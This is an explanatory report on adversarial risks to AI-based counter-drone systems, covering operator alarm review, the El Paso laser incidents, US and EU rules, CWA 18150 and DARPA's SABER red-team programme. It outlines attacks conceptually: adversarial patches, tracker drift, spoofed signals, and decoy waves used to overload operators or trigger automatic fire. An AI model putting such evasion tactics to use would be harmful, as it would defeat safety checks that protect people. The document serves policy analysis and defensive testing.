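Many systems have a person review each alarm before anyone acts on it. If the operator in this example correctly rejects 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of real ones, the share of accepted alarms that are real rises from 9% to 48%, but the share of hostile drones that the system misses also rises, from 1% to about 6%. Like a rule that two sensors must agree, this kind of review can only reject alarms, so it cannot recover a drone that the model never flagged.

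The gain from having an operator review alarms depends on whether the operator has evidence that the model did not use or misinterpreted. An operator who sees only the label "drone" and a confidence score has little reason to disagree. If such an operator rejected only half of the false alarms, 16% of the accepted alarms would be correct.

Some attacks are easier for a person to notice than others. An adversarial patch fools a detector, but someone watching the video can usually still see the vehicle. The radio signal that hid a drone in the Israeli experiment left the drone's bursts clearly visible in the spectrogram, but an operator reading only a list of recognised drones would not see them. A good radar decoy can fool the operator too. Operators therefore need to see the original picture or signal beside the model's label, and preferably data from another type of sensor. Military & Aerospace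 Electronics suggests using radar and cameras to help interpret unfamiliar radio signals.

The operator also needs time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in 36 seconds. At a site with 8,000 tracks an hour, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them raises about 80 false alarms an hour. If each takes 30 seconds to check, one operator spends 40 minutes of every hour on them. An attacker who could fabricate another 40 alarms an hour would take up the operator's remaining 20 minutes.

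### Two laser incidents near El Paso

Reports of counter-drone lasers near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026 illustrate how serious the consequences of an identification error can be, although important details are still disputed. Late on 10 February, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around the city, then lifted it within hours. The Trump administration blamed drones flown by Mexican drug cartels, but officials told reporters that the FAA was worried that a military laser could endanger air traffic, according to the German broadcaster DW.

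An unnamed US official told NPR (2026) that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use an anti-drone laser against a suspected cartel drone, and that the agency had shot down what now appeared to be a mylar party balloon. Two sources also described a shootdown in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026), and one said the object was a balloon. *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) also linked the closure to the border agency's use of the laser.

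However, the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported two weeks later that this firing "did not hit a target". This could mean that the shot missed, or that the object it hit was not a real target. Anonymous sources gave the balloon explanation, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

According to the same report, members of Congress said on 26 February that the military had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone, and the FAA closed more airspace in response. The Associated Press wrote that it was not clear why the military had fired. A classifier that labelled the object a drone would have been right, but shape, sound and radar echo cannot establish who is flying it. Even a perfect classifier therefore cannot prevent this kind of error unless the agencies also share their flight plans or the drone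 transmits its identity.

None of these reports attributes either incident to an adversarial input, or even to a learned model, so they are evidence only about consequences. The first shot, whatever it hit, contributed to a closure that Kim and colleagues say stranded some travellers. It also showed that the agency that authorised the laser and the agency responsible for aircraft had not agreed on when it was safe to fire, a problem that better perception would not solve.

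### What testing and law require

US policy and European law both mention adversarial attacks, but neither appears to prescribe a specific adversarial test for a drone detector.

#### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that apply force, including non-lethal force such as jamming. Sensors that only alert a guard are outside its scope because they are not weapon systems.

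The directive requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic tests. These must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must also design weapons that use AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". A program that ignored adversarial inputs altogether would have difficulty meeting these requirements. But the directive's policy and responsibilities sections do not specify which attacks to test, how much the attacker should know or what score a system must reach. A tester could also argue that optimised attacks are not yet practicable countermeasures, because there are doubts about whether they would work in the field.

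Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. An approved weapon needs approval again if changes to its algorithms or to the countermeasures it is expected to face put it outside the scope of the original review. In principle, a newly discovered attack could therefore trigger a new review.

Most counter-drone weapons can avoid this senior review, though not the tests. The directive exempts three relevant groups:

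- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- autonomous weapons that fire at equipment such as drones, not at people, under an operator's supervision, to defend a staffed base against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

People routinely confuse these categories, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The distinction also gives less protection than it may seem to. A human operator may select a truck as the target, but the drone will follow something else if its tracker drifts to another object, as trackers did when shown the FlyTrap umbrella. The directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to stop or ask the operator, but the software gets no signal to do either when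 the tracker has high confidence in the wrong object.

Evidence also suggests that practice falls short of policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, not from the directive, so the survey does not show that any project broke the directive's rules on testing.

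A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised text appears to have become public by late 2026.

#### European law and the NIST taxonomy

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Developers must take measures "where appropriate" against threats that include inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article does not specify an attack to run or a minimum score. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, but that category does not include drone detectors.

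The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the same detector could be exempt at an army base but not at a prison. Even at the prison, the Act's strictest robustness requirements, in Article 15, apply only if the system counts as high-risk, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention drone detection. Many of the systems most likely to face a capable attacker are therefore not covered by these requirements.

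NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning helps testers state what an attacker wants, knows and can change. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark. A buyer could use its terms in a contract, for example to require a black-box evasion test with a stated number of queries, but would have to choose the test and the acceptable result.

#### A common field test for counter-drone systems

The European project COURAGEOUS developed a standard way to compare counter-drone systems. Geert De Cubber, whose department at Belgium's military academy worked on the project, told Janes (2023) that several companies' claims to detect 90% or 95% of drones were "worthless" because there was no standard test.

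The resulting method, CWA 18150, sets out scenarios such as protecting a nuclear power plant or a public event, and defines what users need and what a system has to do in each. CEN-CENELEC's *New CWA for monitoring the misuse of drones* (2024) explains that the tests vary the environment and the type of drone, and concentrate on detection, tracking and identification rather than on stopping the drone. As a workshop agreement, CWA 18150 has less formal standing than a full European standard, and its use is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

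The method CEN-CENELEC describes could be a good basis for a test against optimised attacks, although CEN-CENELEC does not describe it as one. Testers could fly a drone through a standard scenario with no pattern, with a random pattern and with an optimised one. They could then measure how the optimisation affects a complete system, including its tracker and operators, which very few published experiments have done.

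### SABER and tests outside the laboratory

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to find out whether attacks on military AI work in practice. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, where they have complete control over the data.

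SABER will set up a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. The programme covers autonomous ground and air vehicles. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and LiDAR, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on more than one sensor, and may combine physical objects with ordinary cyberattacks. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about the system under test, so the results could show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

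AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage followed by a nine-month exercise. The organisers plan to run four rounds of tests during the exercise to establish baselines for attackers and defenders and to improve the red team's methods on unmanned ground vehicles.

The latest public news is about contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award that includes field tests. No test results appear to be public as of late 2026, and some may remain secret because they would describe weaknesses in equipment the military uses.

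Tests with SABER could show several things that recorded images cannot, such as whether an attack still works despite movement, weather and a second sensor. The results would apply most directly to autonomous vehicles. A ground-based counter-drone system would still need its own tests, because it has to detect small objects against the sky from much further away.

### The dispute over automated action

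Some officials and campaigners want to keep people in control until developers have shown that a system is robust. Others argue that slow human decisions also lead to deaths, and that an imperfect model can be better than the defence it replaces.

#### The case for restriction

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the presidential memorandum, warning that a rapid update of the directive could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already criticised the existing directive because it lets officials waive some senior reviews and leaves key terms ambiguous.

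The technical evidence supports part of this caution. Different human operators tend to make different mistakes, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. An opponent who finds an input that fools one copy may therefore be able to use it against all of them until the developer updates the model. A low error rate in ordinary tests gives little information about this risk, because those tests do not include an opponent who searches for errors.

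It is hard to decide when developers have shown that a system resists attacks well enough. Mathematical guarantees cover only narrow cases, so officials who demand proof that no attack can succeed will never approve a system that uses a learned model. A workable restriction has to define the attacker, the test and the pass mark, and the current rules do not define them.

#### The case for speed

In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to approve counter-drone systems faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials are to issue interim approvals when tests show low or manageable risk, and to reuse test results that another agency has accepted. The department later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’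 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo does not change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone systems.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. The doctrine says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

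The argument about speed is strongest in a mass attack. If 30 drones arrive within five minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to decide on each, the operator can deal with only 15 in that time. If every response requires a human decision, the other 15 drones get no response. It is therefore fairer to compare an autonomous system with an overloaded operator than with a perfect defence.

Delaying a system for better tests also lets through drones it could have stopped. Suppose a base faces one hostile drone a month, and a system available now would stop 60% of them, while another year of testing and repairs would raise that to 80%. Fielding the system now would stop about seven drones in the first year. If the early version were never improved, the delayed version would need three years in service to catch up. If the base fields the early version and updates it after the tests, it gets most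 of the benefit of both.

This calculation changes if opponents learn to fool the early version. If its success rate fell from 60% to 10%, it would stop about one drone a year, and the base might already have cut back on guards because it trusted the system. Nobody has published a fielded system's success rate against an opponent trying to deceive its model, which is the figure needed to settle the question.

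An interim approval under the memo that is based on ordinary tests covers ordinary errors but leaves the risk from an adaptive opponent unknown. Reused test results also may not hold at a new site with a different camera or background, since a change of thermal camera alone can noticeably reduce a detector's accuracy. The memo limits reuse to commanders who face the same threat, which helps only if officials also check that the sensors and surroundings are similar. The memo also spares passive sensors from extensive legal review, which is reasonable for a receiver that alerts a guard but less so if the receiver's output can trigger a weapon.

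#### Automation only during a raid

The two positions conflict less over alerts and camera cues, where an error does little harm and a person can correct it. They conflict most over weapons that fire without a separate human decision. The harm from a mistaken shot depends on location, since firing at a harmless decoy over a battlefield wastes ammunition but firing at a balloon beside an international airport may put passengers at risk.

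One compromise would be to let operators switch on automatic fire only during a raid, when most objects in the air are hostile and people cannot keep up. The directive's exemption for staffed bases follows similar reasoning. But an attacker could send a wave of cheap decoys to get operators to switch on automatic fire, then exploit the model's errors while nobody is checking each target.
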